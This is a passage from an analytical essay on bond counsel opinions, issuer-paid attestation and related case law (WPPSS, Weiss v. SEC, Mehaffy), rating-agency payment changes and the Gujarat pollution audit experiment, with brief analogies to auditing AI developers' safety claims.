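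Counsel examined all 88 contracts but would not give an opinion on 16, in ten cases because they were not certain enough that the utility had the power to sign. Neither the letters nor the offering documents mentioned this. A Moody's analyst saw the number 72 and wrongly concluded that counsel had examined only that many. The offering documents stated, in a passage the two firms prepared, that each participant was obligated to pay.

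Some Idaho cities were among the doubtful participants. In January 1975 Houghton Cluck advised Wood Dawson that these cities "should not be allowed in". In March, lawyers for the cities, Bonneville and others met in Portland and tentatively agreed to bring a test case. About a week later Houghton Cluck dropped the idea. It told the cities' lawyers that there was no time, that the cities had the necessary authority, and that if a court disagreed they would not have to pay. This reassured the cities, but nobody told the prospective lenders.

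The project's backers wanted utilities from several states because they hoped broad regional support would help persuade Congress to let Bonneville buy the plants' output. Counsel later defended their silence by pointing to the step-up clause. The 16 utilities accounted for 4.06 percent of the expected output, so if all of them dropped out, the others' bills would rise by only about 4.2 percent. The arithmetic is right, and the doubtful contracts did not cause the default. But an investor who knew that specialists doubted ten signatures might have asked how sure they were about the others.

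Counsel gave an unqualified opinion on the Washington contracts despite several warnings. In November 1973 Houghton Cluck had noted possible legal obstacles to notes backed by municipalities that were not members of the Supply System. Around the time the utilities were signing, Bonneville's industrial customers told the firm that a take-or-pay clause in their own proposed contract would make it a loan guarantee rather than a purchase of power. In 1961 utilities had accepted the risk of paying for a small hydroelectric plant even if it never produced power, but all of them were members of the Supply System and could be seen as paying for their own project. Only 19 of the 88 participants in Projects 4 and 5 were members.

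On earlier projects, the lawyers had brought test cases or asked for new legislation to clear up similar doubts. They testified that on this project they did not consider a test case for the Washington utilities. No memorandum recorded what they had researched or why they had concluded that the contracts were valid. SEC staff found about eleven pages of handwritten notes by one principal lawyer and fifteen by another, along with copies of statutes and cases.

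### Who paid for the mistake

Bondholders sued nearly everyone involved, including both law firms. They alleged, among other things, that someone should have filed a test case before the first sale. A trial court dismissed the whole complaint, but the Washington Supreme Court revived their state securities law claims in *Haberman v. WPPSS* (1987).

The law let a buyer sue the "seller", but the bondholders had bought from underwriters, not from lawyers or engineers. In *Haberman v. Washington Public Power Supply System*, the court held that anyone whose conduct was a "substantial contributive factor" in the sale could count as a seller. Otherwise, it reasoned, an issuer could escape liability by selling through a middleman. Pearson dissented, arguing for a direct link between buyer and defendant and objecting that the majority had let some claims of negligent misrepresentation go forward.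 The court decided only that the bondholders could try to prove their case, and did not find that either law firm had done anything wrong.

Bondholders also sued the State of Washington, chiefly over the State Auditor's certification of the bonds. *Hoffer v. State* (Durham, 1989) records that the court first revived eight of the nine claims before it and then agreed to reconsider two of them.

The main federal lawsuit went to trial in September 1988 and ended in settlements of roughly $700 million from utilities, underwriters, professional firms and others, or about 30 cents per dollar of bonds before legal fees. By the time the trial opened, the trustee's lawyers alone had reportedly received $76 million.

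The SEC closed its investigation that same month without charging anyone. Its chairman, David Ruder, said that responsibility was hard to assign among so many parties, that a case would be expensive, and that private lawsuits were already under way. He preferred new rules for the whole market. No regulator penalized either law firm, though together they had signed 28 opinion letters on contracts that turned out to be worthless to investors.

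### Independence, competence or scope

Although the issuer hired both firms, there isn't much evidence that money corrupted the opinion on the Washington contracts. A trial judge with no client and a dissenting justice also concluded that the contracts were binding. So did lawyers for the individual utilities, who had good reason to keep their clients out of an unlawful contract. Because people with such different interests agreed, the opinion looks like an honest judgment about unsettled law.

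It was still a poor opinion, because counsel were too confident. Washington had no statute or decision on take-or-pay contracts, and a line of cases resolved doubts against municipal power. An unqualified opinion then meant that it would be unreasonable for a court to hold the contrary. A sensible lawyer could have thought the contracts probably valid, but it is hard to see how anyone could have been that sure. SEC staff took no position on whether the ruling was to be expected. On the evidence in their report, the opinion was unjustified when counsel signed it, and would have been even if the court had later upheld the contracts.

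Lack of independence probably mattered more in how the lawyers handled those doubts. A test case would have taken time, and the issuer was in a hurry to borrow. With the Idaho cities, the lawyers saw the problem, proposed the remedy, dropped it for lack of time and told investors nothing. A lawyer working for the buyers would have had much less reason to keep to the issuer's timetable.

The narrow scope of the opinion explains some of the investors' losses, but not the central one. No legal opinion would have revealed that in November 1980 a quick internal review put the cost of the five plants $4.4 billion above budget, or that management rejected the figure and never disclosed it. Rising costs ended work on the plants, but if the contracts had been valid, the utilities' customers would still have had to pay for them. Counsel had vouched for the promise that was supposed to protect bondholders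 if the project failed.

The step-up clause gave less protection than it seemed to. It could absorb the loss of a few utilities that failed for separate reasons, but every participant had signed the same 63-page form, so a single legal error removed 28 of them at once, and the rest followed. A second law firm's identical letter added little safety for the same reason. If one attester signs the same statement for every AI developer, or several attesters copy one another's method, a flaw in the method would likewise undermine all the statements.

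### Later attacks on debt already sold

After the Washington default, issuers rarely argued that their own debt was void until Detroit went bankrupt. In 2014 the city made that claim about more than $1 billion of certificates. It had raised money for its pensions by selling them through specially created corporations, and it now described that structure as an illegal way around its debt limit. The parties settled, so no court made a final ruling on whether the certificates were valid.

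Puerto Rico's federal oversight board similarly challenged $6 billion of general obligation bonds in 2019, arguing that the government had exceeded its constitutional powers by issuing them. Buccola and Buccola argued that innocent buyers of those bonds should win under the reasoning of the nineteenth-century cases. No court had to decide this question either, because the restructuring plan that a federal judge approved in January 2022 settled the dispute as part of a general reduction of the island's debts.

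In *Tillman v. Pritzker*, a taxpayer named John Tillman asked an Illinois court in 2019 for permission to sue over billions of dollars of state bonds, some of them sixteen years old. The trial court refused, but an appeals court reinstated the case in August 2020. The Illinois Supreme Court ended it in 2021, holding that Tillman had waited too long, so the bondholders kept their money and bond counsel's reasoning was never tested.

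### Asking a court before the sale

All three challenges came after the issuer had spent the money. Many states let an issuer settle the question before it sells the bonds by asking a court to declare them valid in a validation proceeding.

In Florida, for example, Maple Fork, the invented school district, would file a complaint in the local circuit court against the state and the district's own taxpayers, property owners and citizens. It would publish a newspaper notice telling them when and where to object. A public prosecutor, the state attorney, would examine the complaint and have to oppose it if it appeared defective. If the judge approved the bonds and no appeal succeeded, the judgment would bind everybody, including taxpayers who had not read the notice.

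The issuer normally pays for the case, including its own lawyers, but it doesn't choose the judge, and the judge earns nothing extra if the bonds close. The main drawback is delay. An unopposed case may take a couple of months, while an appeal can hold up a new school for a year or more. In an unopposed case, the judge may also hear only one side, which is why the state attorney's duty to look for defects matters.

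Washington's lawyers had used a looser version of the same idea. In *PUD 1 v. Taxpayers of Snohomish County* (1971), the state's Supreme Court upheld a plan for public and private utilities to build a coal plant together, because each public participant was buying an ownership share and was liable only for its own debts. The 1976 contracts lacked both features, among others. A test case on the contracts might well have failed, but the Supply System would have found out before it borrowed $2.25 billion, and could then have asked the legislature for a law like South Carolina's.

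A judgment also settles only what the issuer puts before the court. If the Supply System had asked whether it could issue revenue bonds, it would probably have won, and investors would have been no safer. It needed a ruling on the utilities' power to promise payment, which for the out-of-state participants might have required cases in other states.

### The Texas attorney general

Before a bond sale can close in Texas, the issuer must send the proposed security and the record of its proceedings to the state's attorney general for review, according to the law firm FBT Gibbons. Once the attorney general approves, the bonds become "valid and incontestable" except for a defect under the Texas Constitution. The Texas Attorney General says the requirement covers the public securities of state agencies, districts and municipalities, and of nonprofit corporations that act for them.

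Here too, the issuer pays for the examination, but it cannot choose a more lenient examiner. The fee is set by statute, and the state keeps it even after refusing approval, so the state does not lose money by refusing. Bond counsel still prepares the record and usually gives an opinion as well.

The attorney general's approval also changes who bears the cost of a mistake. If bond counsel wrongly concludes that Maple Fork's election was proper, the bondholders may lose their money. But if the attorney general approves the bonds after making the same mistake about a state statutory requirement, the bonds are still valid and taxpayers must repay them. Texas can do this because validity is a legal status that the state confers, whereas an official's approval couldn't make an AI developer's claim about its safety tests true.

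Whether the bonds' interest is free of federal income tax depends on federal law, and the Internal Revenue Service does not have to accept a state's view of it. Investors therefore still want a tax opinion from bond counsel, even after the Texas review or a state court's judgment. Neither the review nor the judgment covers the borrower's ability to pay.

Mandatory review also gives the reviewer power over other matters. In January 2023, the Texas Attorney General wrote to bond counsel rejecting Citigroup's standing letter, a general statement that the bank complied with certain state contracting laws. A January 2025 letter to bond counsel addressed suspended reviews concerning membership in a climate initiative for asset managers. These disputes had little to do with whether a school district may borrow. In January 2026, the office began requiring issuers to certify that they would not spend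 bond money on unconstitutional purposes, including diversity programs that the office considers unlawful.

FBT Gibbons noted that the new certificate appears to cover payments to construction contractors and subcontractors, whose practices a school district may know little about. It was also unclear whether, and for how long, the attorney general would accept an issuer's certificate without independently investigating the facts. If the office does, the public reviewer will rely on the borrower for facts, much as private bond counsel does.

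## Weiss v. SEC: liability for an opinion without a reasonable basis

A small borrowing in western Pennsylvania led to a legal dispute over how much checking bond counsel must do before giving an opinion. In the spring of 2000 an investment banker, L. Andrew Shupe, read in the newspapers that the Neshannock Township School District was considering construction work. He proposed that it borrow $9.6 million and offered the job of bond counsel to his friend Ira Weiss, a Pittsburgh lawyer who had worked with him on more than twenty municipal deals. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Ira Weiss* (2005), Shupe added that if Weiss did not write the opinion, he "could get it done elsewhere". The district formally hired Weiss, but Shupe had brought him the work and might bring him more.

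### Borrowing in order to invest

Under Shupe's plan, the district would borrow for three years at 5.10 percent, buy US Treasury securities yielding 6.56 percent and keep the difference, which he estimated at $225,000 after costs. The district could borrow at the lower rate only because the interest it paid would be exempt from federal income tax, so federal taxpayers would in effect have funded the profit. To prevent this, tax law generally withdraws the exemption from "arbitrage bonds", whose issuers invest the proceeds at a higher yield than the bonds pay.

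There is an exception for issuers that are going to build something. *Weiss, Ira v. SEC* (Randolph, 2006) explains that an issuer may invest the proceeds of up to $10 million of bonds for three years and keep the profit if it meets certain conditions. On the date of issue, it must reasonably expect to spend at least 85 percent of the money on capital projects within three years, to make binding commitments for at least 5 percent within six months, and to carry the work forward with due diligence. The test is what a prudent person who knew the facts would have expected, so good intentions are not enough. If the expectation was reasonable and the work later stalls, the notes stay tax-exempt.

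For Neshannock, 85 percent came to about $8.2 million and 5 percent to $480,000. An architect's report had estimated that repairs and renovations to the elementary school would cost nearly $5 million, so that work alone would not have used enough of the money. Board members thought the total would reach $9 or $10 million if they also built a separate middle school, but they had not agreed to build one, and some residents were upset about the idea. The board had also promised public hearings before any final decision but held none before it sold the notes.

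### What Weiss asked and what he skipped

Weiss first called the superintendent, who told him that plans for the elementary school were somewhat uncertain, that there was no consensus on the middle school, and that an architect was "on board". The district's regular lawyer, Richard Flannery, was uneasy because the district had previously borrowed only when it was nearly ready to start work. Weiss wrote to reassure him before meeting the board or reading any documents. In the letter, he cited his experience with similar notes. He was listed in the Red Book directory, but he had never given an opinion on notes structured like these.

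At a board meeting on May 8, Shupe described borrowing to invest as a loophole. Weiss knew this misstated the law, but told the board only that it "wasn't exactly the case". He said the district had to have projects and spend the money within three years, but did not mention the six-month commitment or the need for diligence. Board members asked whether the scheme was too good to be true, and one of them, Gina Hennon, remembered Weiss answering that it was legal and an opportunity not to be missed. When Weiss mentioned the architect, the members nodded. He took the nods as confirmation and never asked to see a contract. The district did not formally retain the architect until October 2001.

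Weiss asked for a list of projects with their costs. The superintendent sent a list of 33 projects that the district was "contemplating undertaking", without any costs. Weiss asked again, got nothing, and went ahead with his opinion. The list was the only district document he examined. Bond lawyers in the 1920s had insisted on certified minutes and newspaper clippings. The minutes alone would have shown Weiss that the board had not approved any of the projects.

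Treasury rules also require an official of the issuer to certify the facts and estimates behind its expectations. Weiss drafted the district's certificate himself. It stated that the district expected to pass each test, but gave no figures and did not describe the project. Flannery assumed that the draft was in order because it came from bond counsel. The business manager later testified that she signed it "pretty much having no idea what the document meant". Weiss then relied on the certificate for his opinion, so the district's assurance to him was largely his own wording.

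The note sale closed on June 28, 2000. In his opinion letter, Weiss stated without qualification that the interest was exempt from federal income tax and that the notes were not arbitrage bonds. He also wrote that the district had "determined to undertake" projects costing more than $10 million, which was untrue. In a second letter, he wrote that nothing had led him to believe the offering document was misleading. The purchase agreement required both letters. Weiss received $9,509.63 from the money investors paid for the notes.

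The district spent none of the proceeds on construction. The IRS had begun to examine three-year notes in Pennsylvania after hearing that some school districts were "bragging" about their profits, and in November 2000 it wrote to Neshannock. The district redeemed the notes the following May, with a profit of about $150,000. The IRS then reached a preliminary view that the interest was taxable. Weiss had counted on school repairs to satisfy the 5 percent test, but the board did not authorize them until June 2001. They cost about $350,000, which would have been too little to meet the test even if the district had started them on time.

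### An opinion implies an investigation

The SEC charged Weiss under the antifraud provisions of federal securities law. An administrative law judge cleared him after a four-day hearing, but in December 2005 the commissioners reversed that decision, with one dissent, and found that he had been at least negligent. A federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld their ruling in November 2006.

Weiss argued that his letters contained opinions and that an opinion is not a misstatement of fact. Randolph, writing for the court, rejected this argument. Under securities law, a person who gives an opinion implicitly represents that it is given in good faith and has a reasonable basis. An opinion has a reasonable basis only if its author has reasonably investigated the underlying facts. Weiss may have sincerely believed that the notes were tax-exempt, but he had also implicitly told investors that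 he had investigated the facts, and he had barely done so.

Weiss's other main defense was that he was entitled to rely on his client's certified statements. The court accepted that counsel may sometimes rely on such statements but held that these were too vague. The decision does not require bond counsel to audit their clients. Weiss could have answered much of the objection by reading the minutes, calling the architect and insisting on the cost estimates, which might have taken him a day. He would then probably have had to refuse to give the opinion.

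The SEC's *Municipal Bond Participants* (2017), a compilation of its cases, includes a 1977 decision in which a federal court in Oklahoma cleared a bond counsel named Andrew Haswell. He had delivered opinions without insisting on seeing the underwriter's final offering circular. The court thought a more careful lawyer might have insisted, but it required fraud or extreme recklessness and found neither. In 1980, however, the US Supreme Court held that negligence is enough for liability under two of the provisions the SEC later used against Weiss. The facts also differed, since Weiss made the misstatements himself, while Haswell failed to discover what someone else was telling investors.

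Weiss complained of "fraud by hindsight", saying that nobody could have foreseen the IRS's decision. The SEC answered that he was liable for what he failed to do before the closing, whatever the IRS did afterward. The SEC seems right, because every fact that counted against him was available in June 2000. Oddly, this also means that the government sanctioned Weiss over a tax conclusion that nobody finally proved wrong, since the notes never lost their exemption. The investors complained that an unqualified opinion means the tax risk is too small to affect the price, but these notes carried a substantial risk that Weiss had not measured.

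An attester of AI developers could be held to the same standard. A developer's certificate that it "reasonably expects to comply with its safety framework" would be as empty as Neshannock's, and an attester who relied on it would have no reasonable basis for an opinion, whether or not anyone later proved a breach. But the duty Weiss broke comes from securities law, and a legislature would probably have to pass a statute to extend it to statements about AI safety.

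The profession's customs did not protect Weiss either. Both sides accepted NABL's standards as relevant, but the SEC treated them as only one factor and decided for itself what a reasonably prudent lawyer would do. Cleary Gottlieb's *SEC Finds Lawyer Violated Antifraud Laws by Negligently Issuing Opinions*, a law firm's note on the decision, gives this as one of the reasons the case is notable. The customs would not have helped him much anyway. One of his own expert witnesses testified that the normal practice, on hearing a proposal like Shupe's, was to get up right away and say it was not legal.

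### A buyer who was nobody's client

The SEC can act for the public, but investors who lose money want to sue the lawyer themselves. They did not hire the lawyer, which is an obstacle to suing. The Colorado Supreme Court addressed this obstacle in *Mehaffy, Rider, Windholz & Wilson v. Central Bank Denver, N.A.* (Erickson, 1995).

The town of Winter Park had set up an authority to redevelop blighted areas and pay for the work out of the resulting growth in property taxes. State law required the town council to hold a public hearing and make specific findings before it approved the plan, including that there was a feasible way to rehouse displaced residents. The council instead put the plan to the voters, who approved it 72 to 53 on a ballot measure that recited the findings. The local school district sued, claiming the council had never properly made the findings.

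Central Bank Denver was considering buying $4 million of the authority's notes, which would finance a parking garage, but would not buy them if the lawsuit was a real threat. The town's lawyers and bond counsel stated in letters that the suit had no merit, and the bank bought the notes in September 1984. It bought replacement notes the following February, after more letters to the same effect.

In April 1985 the trial judge dismissed the suit, ruling that the council had made the findings. Less than three weeks later James Windholz, one of the lawyers, filed a joint statement in which the parties told the judge that the council had not made the findings before sending the plan to the voters. On October 23 the judge agreed to reconsider. The next day Windholz signed another letter calling the suit meritless, and the bank bought $5,015,000 of bonds. In March 1986 the judge ruled against the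 town. The county stopped passing on the taxes, and the bonds defaulted.

The bank's malpractice claim failed because malpractice is a breach of a lawyer's duty of care to a client, and the bank was not a client. Its claim for negligent misrepresentation survived. That claim covers someone who, in the course of business, carelessly supplies false information to guide others in a transaction, even without a contract or professional relationship. It protects the limited group whom the supplier means to guide, if they were justified in relying on the information. Courts usually hesitate to make lawyers liable to outsiders because the outsiders may be opponents in a lawsuit or unlimited in number. In this case, the outsider was a single bank on friendly terms with the town, and the lawyers had written the letters to persuade it to buy.

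The lawyers also argued that they had given opinions about law, and that such opinions cannot be misrepresentations. The court thought the opinion letters mixed law with fact, since a statement that the town had complied with the statute implied that the council had made its findings. The lawyers' other defense relied on letters in which the bank had agreed that it was relying on its own investigation. The court found those letters ambiguous and left the question for trial.

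Chief Justice Rovira dissented. He wrote that the bank was a sophisticated buyer, that the dispute was public, and that the lawyers owed their loyalty to the town. He also noted that the bank had sued the town and the authority too late, which left the lawyers as the only defendants. He had a good point about the 1984 letters, because the facts about the ballot were on record and the dispute was over whether they satisfied the statute, a legal question on which a judge at first agreed with the lawyers. The October 1985 letter is much harder to defend, because by then Windholz had conceded the missing step in court and the judge had just reopened the case.

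The bank's case never went to trial. In an opinion by Judge Davidson, an appeals court later affirmed the dismissal of the surviving claims because they had also been filed too late. The case widened bond counsel's liability in principle, but these lawyers paid no damages.

How far such liability extends beyond a single bank depends on the state and the kind of claim. NABL describes a 1994 federal appeal in which investors could pursue a fraud claim against the author of a tax opinion even though the opinion stated that only the client could rely on it. It also cites a 2008 Oregon decision that bond counsel owes a duty to the client and to intended beneficiaries, but not to a member of the public in the place that issues the bonds. People whom a dangerous AI model might injure seem more like the Oregon resident than the Denver bank, because they will not have bought anything in reliance on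 the attestation and most will never have heard of it.

### What the tax authorities can do

The IRS has two tools of its own. Circular 230, the Treasury Department's rules for people who practice before the IRS, applies to most bond counsel because they give written tax advice. It requires due diligence and forbids unreasonable reliance on a client's statements. According to NABL's summary, it also forbids advisers from taking into account the chance that the IRS will never audit the transaction, or will settle if it does.

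Breaking these rules can bring a public reprimand, suspension or disbarment from practice before the IRS, and a fine of up to the gross income from the misconduct. Section 6700 of the tax code also penalizes anyone who helps sell bonds and makes a statement about their tax benefits that they know, or have reason to know, is materially false. The threat of penalties creates a further conflict of interest. If the IRS examines a bond issue, the issuer often wants its original bond counsel to defend it, but counsel may be worried about being penalized personally. NABL reports that the IRS generally asks the issuer for a written waiver first.

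The conduct of Michael McCall, the bond lawyer whom the IRS suspended in 2010, was worse than Weiss's. The IRS's *Bond Attorney Suspended for 24 Months* (2010) describes an undisclosed payment to him from bond proceeds that the developer had received. McCall admitted giving false opinions knowingly, recklessly or through gross incompetence. The suspension came more than nine years after the sewer district issued the bonds in October 2000, and after the bonds had defaulted.

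Recent SEC figures provide little information about bond counsel in particular. Bond Case Briefs' *SEC More Than Doubles Muni Enforcement Filings in FY 2024* (2024) reports that municipal cases more than doubled in fiscal 2024, while the agency's total enforcement actions fell 26 percent, to 583. The SEC's list of municipal cases from 2022 to early 2024 includes underwriters, financial advisers, an auditor and a former mayor. Cleary Gottlieb noted at the time of *Weiss* that the SEC rarely sanctioned lawyers for wrong legal judgments, even negligent ones, unless they acted in bad faith.

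### Who absorbs the mistake

The Neshannock noteholders paid no extra tax. In 2002 the district settled with the IRS by handing over its investment profit, and the notes kept their tax exemption. The investors would have owed the tax on the interest, but the IRS treats the issuer as the taxpayer in an audit, so it negotiates with a single school district instead of pursuing hundreds of bondholders. The district can pay to settle, and has good reason to, since it will want to borrow again.

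The settlement shows that a bad opinion can leave investors with no losses, though one case is not enough to tell how often this happens. A low rate of loss on municipal bonds is therefore weak evidence that bond opinions are accurate, because the rate would be about the same if issuers were quietly paying for counsel's mistakes. Audits reveal errors only in the issues that the IRS examines, and the IRS might never have examined Neshannock's if other districts had not talked about their profits.

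Withdrawing a bad opinion after closing would not help investors much either. They have already paid, and the announcement would make their bonds harder to sell. When the IRS letter arrived, Weiss helped the district redeem the notes, which at least returned the investors' money. Counsel can protect investors better by refusing to give the opinion before the sale. The Winter Park lawyers could have refused three times, because the authority needed new letters each time it borrowed.

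### Too small to deter

The SEC ordered Weiss to repay his fee with interest and not to break the same law again. It did not fine or suspend him, and it rejected its staff's proposal to put conditions on his written opinions for five years. The penalties for the others involved were also fairly light. The district repaid $28,904, on top of its settlement with the IRS. The SEC barred Shupe from working with brokers or dealers, but waived repayment of his $15,043 because of his finances.

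Taking back the fee cannot deter a lawyer who thinks only about money. If the lawyer earns a fee F for an opinion they should have refused to give, and the chance of getting caught is q, the expected gain is F − qF, which is positive unless discovery is certain. If the IRS also imposes the largest fine that Circular 230 allows, which equals the fee, the expected gain becomes F − 2qF, which is still positive whenever q is below one half.

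Liability to investors is a far bigger threat. The notes paid 5.25 percent, or $504,000 over the year they were outstanding. Holders taxed at 35 percent would have owed $176,400 on that interest, more than eighteen times Weiss's fee. For a lawyer liable for that amount, the fee would be worth the risk only if the chance of having to pay were below about 5 percent. But the settlement spared the investors this tax, so they could not sue to recover it. Such a settlement protects bondholders best after a mistake, but it also weakens counsel's strongest financial reason to avoid one.

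So the official penalties are too small to deter bond lawyers by themselves, at least from negligence. Suspension is a serious threat to a tax lawyer, but McCall's case involved admitted falsehoods and took most of a decade. The cost of fighting the case probably hurt Weiss more than repaying $9,509.63, and perhaps the publicity did too. NABL still uses his case to teach other bond lawyers. Otherwise, deterrence depends on the risk of losing future clients, which depends on underwriters hearing about the mistake.

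None of these penalties helps a lawyer who refuses to sign an opinion. If Weiss had turned Shupe down, another firm might have signed, and investors would probably never have learned of the refusal. Securities law has addressed a similar problem for auditors. NABL's *SEC and FINRA Enforcement* (2023) describes a school district whose auditor kept raising concerns about possible fraud. According to the SEC, the district refused to approve the fees needed to finish the audit, dismissed the firm, and sold $100 million of bonds in December 2016 using an offering document that included the previous year's clean audit report. The SEC brought a case because the district had not told investors about the auditor's concerns.

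## Bond ratings and Gujarat pollution audits: what happened when the payer changed

Cases such as Weiss's show how particular opinions went wrong, but not whether opinions go wrong more often because the issuer pays. Testing that requires comparing attesters who do the same work but are paid by different parties. Bond counsel's own change from being paid by the buyer to being paid by the issuer took decades and left no obvious comparison, but changes in bond rating and pollution auditing did. In 1974 a credit rating agency stopped charging investors and began charging borrowers, while its main rival kept the same arrangement. In 2009 economists changed the way about half of 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat got their pollution auditors.

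### The agency that switched

A credit rating is an agency's grade, such as AAA or BBB, for how likely a borrower is to repay. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) used to charge the investors who read the ratings. Moody's began charging bond issuers instead in 1970, and S&P did the same in July 1974. For about four years, both agencies rated the same bonds while only Moody's charged the issuers.

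Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, used that gap. They took corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978 and compared the two agencies' ratings of each bond. Moody's charged issuers throughout those years, so its rating could serve as the benchmark. If S and M are the average ratings from S&P and Moody's, the effect of S&P's switch is

(S after − M after) − (S before − M before).

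A recession, or a general loosening of standards that moved both agencies equally, cancels out.

S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's before the switch, but the difference disappeared afterward. In a 2011 summary of the study, Jiang and colleagues put the average rise in S&P's ratings at about 20 percent of a rating category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a whole category. The higher ratings cut the issuer's interest rate by roughly a tenth of a percentage point. That saved the issuer $51,000 a year in 1974, which implies a bond issue of about $51 million.

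S&P gave higher ratings only to bonds that probably earned it higher fees or had lower credit quality. The issuers of those bonds had the most to offer the agency or the most to gain from leniency. This pattern is stronger evidence of the payer's influence than the average rise, because an innocent cause, such as a revised rating manual, would not obviously have favored those issuers.

S&P's higher ratings were not necessarily wrong, though. Jiang and colleagues compare them with ratings from Moody's, which issuers were already paying, so the comparison shows that S&P became more generous but not which level was right. S&P may have been too harsh while investors paid, just as cities in the 1920s suspected that dealers' lawyers were too harsh. Issuers may also have told S&P more once they became its clients, and weak companies with good private news may have gained most from doing so. Jiang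 and colleagues attribute the rise in ratings to conflicts of interest, which seems the more likely explanation because the rise closely followed expected fees. They also cite two newer studies of mortgage-backed securities with consistent results.

### Strict with towns

Municipal bond ratings were unusually strict even though municipal issuers also paid for them, so payment by the issuer is not enough to inflate ratings. *Credit ratings across asset classes* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Hund, 2017) compared default rates, rating changes and other measures of accuracy, and found large and lasting differences between types of bonds with the same grade. In figures the three researchers released in 2011, the agency had downgraded 6.1 percent of A-rated municipal bonds after five years, compared with 27.4 percent of A-rated corporate bonds and 33.3 percent of A-rated structured products, which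 are securities assembled from mortgages and other loans.

Strict ratings of municipal bonds cost towns money. Pension funds and insurers are often allowed to buy only highly rated debt. Fortune's *Report accuses Moody's of ratings bias* (2011) relays the argument that these buyers chose higher-yielding bonds with inflated ratings over municipal bonds, and that taxpayers paid more interest as a result. Moody's told regulators that investors used its ratings to compare risk across types of bonds, but until 2010 it graded municipal bonds on a separate scale. When it moved them to the scale it used for everything else, some ratings rose by as much as three steps, and Moody's said that the bonds' credit quality had not changed.

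So the payer cannot be the whole explanation. *Credit ratings across asset classes* attributes the differences to the agencies' incentives and to the underlying risks of the bonds. A Financial Planning headline is blunter: *Rating Agencies Accused of Favoring Asset Classes That Provide Most Revenue*. A school district might need a rating once in several years, and an agency that lost its business would lose little revenue. A bank that assembles mortgage securities can bring many deals and can take them all to another agency. As with bond counsel, an attester with few clients finds it hard to refuse one. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, an attester who specialized in them would depend on each client much as the agencies depended on the banks.

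Fees and ratings can also rise together for a good reason. Conference slides on municipal finance from XBRL US (2019), a group that promotes standard financial data formats, report that higher fees went with higher ratings among municipal bonds too. The slides suggest that the agencies were probably doing more work on bonds that had lost their insurance, and they describe municipal ratings as historically more accurate than other kinds. A correlation between fees and favorable opinions is therefore a reason to look further, but it doesn't prove that anyone paid for a higher rating.

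Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Israelsen (2018) found that ratings still mattered to investors and issuers after the agencies had damaged their own reputations in the subprime mortgage crisis. When the 2010 change of scale raised some bonds' ratings for reasons unrelated to the towns' finances, yields on those bonds fell relative to the others. Buyers may therefore punish a bad attester much less than the reputation argument assumes.

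### How a plant in Gujarat bought its audit

In 1995 farmers in Gujarat went to court because factories were dumping waste into an irrigation canal. The state's High Court then required the plants most likely to pollute to submit an outside audit every year, in addition to government inspections. Each plant chose a certified auditor, negotiated the fee and paid it. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the water and air, and sent a report to the plant and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

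*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes safeguards that look respectable on paper. An audit team could take on at most 15 plants a year, and an audit firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. The pollution board could decertify an auditor for a false report. If a plant filed no audit, the board could order it closed or have its water and electricity cut off. In practice, about three in ten of the plants in the study filed nothing in a given year, and some of these claimed that the rule did not apply to them.

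Neither the board nor industry thought the system worked. The board gave the reports only a cursory review because it did not believe them, and industry went to court to abolish the audits on the ground that the board did not act on them. Some auditors were evidently not taking the required samples, because their fees would not have covered the work. Taking and analyzing all the samples at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, would have cost about 40,000 rupees. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, and auditors and plants said a report could be bought for 10,000 to 15,000.

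### Four changes at once

The economists worked with the board, which gave the experiment official force. Their sample was all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They randomly assigned 233 plants to new rules, while the other 240 kept hiring and paying their own auditors.

Under the new rules, the researchers randomly assigned each plant an auditor, whom the plant had to use. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and leave a small profit. The fund held money raised for the study, so the plants paid their auditors nothing.

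Engineers from independent colleges then rechecked a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings. They arrived unannounced, typically ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants at the same places. The colleges did not compete with the auditors for business, because their license covered a different class of plants. Auditors knew these back-checks could happen but not when or where.

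In the second year the researchers added a bonus for accuracy. For each pollutant they calculated

(auditor's reading − back-check reading) ÷ standard deviation of the back-check readings,

and combined the results into a score for each auditor. A score of zero meant that the auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average remained 45,000, so the bonus moved money from careless auditors to careful ones without raising the total bill.

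Near the end of the second year, the same colleges also checked a sample of the plants that still chose their own auditors. Those auditors had no warning, and the results did not affect their pay. The researchers could therefore compare both systems against independent measurements.

### What the back-checks found

The limit for soot and dust from a boiler chimney was 150 milligrams per cubic meter. Auditors hired by the plants reported that 93 percent of plants were under that limit, but back-checks found 59 percent of them over it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, compared with 19 percent of the back-check readings.

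The auditors' readings clustered just under the limit, but the back-checks did not, which shows that the auditors were making up numbers that looked compliant but unremarkable. If plants had cleaned up only as much as the law demanded, or officials had set the limit where most plants already were, the back-checks would have clustered there too.

Across all pollutants, back-checks found 55.7 percent of readings at these plants within the limits and 44.3 percent in violation. The auditors reported another 28.8 percent of readings as within the limits, which means they reported about two in three violations as compliant.

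The new rules cut the rate of false passes by 23.4 percentage points, or about 80 percent. By the same arithmetic, auditors under these rules still hid about one violation in seven. That is a large improvement, but anyone who depended on a single report would still have reason to worry.

The results suggest that audits didn't improve simply because better auditors volunteered for better pay. Nine audit firms in the first year and fifteen in the second worked under both systems at once. When the economists compared each firm's audits under the two systems, the firm still reported more violations at the plants they had assigned to it than at the plants that had hired it. The same firms were doing both honest and dishonest audits in the same season. This is the most important result for anyone who hopes to solve the problem by certifying trustworthy attesters, since all of these firms were already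 certified.

The plants responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new rules. J-PAL, a network of economists who run randomized trials, puts the reduction at 28 percent in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the effect. With the highest readings capped, the reduction was between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

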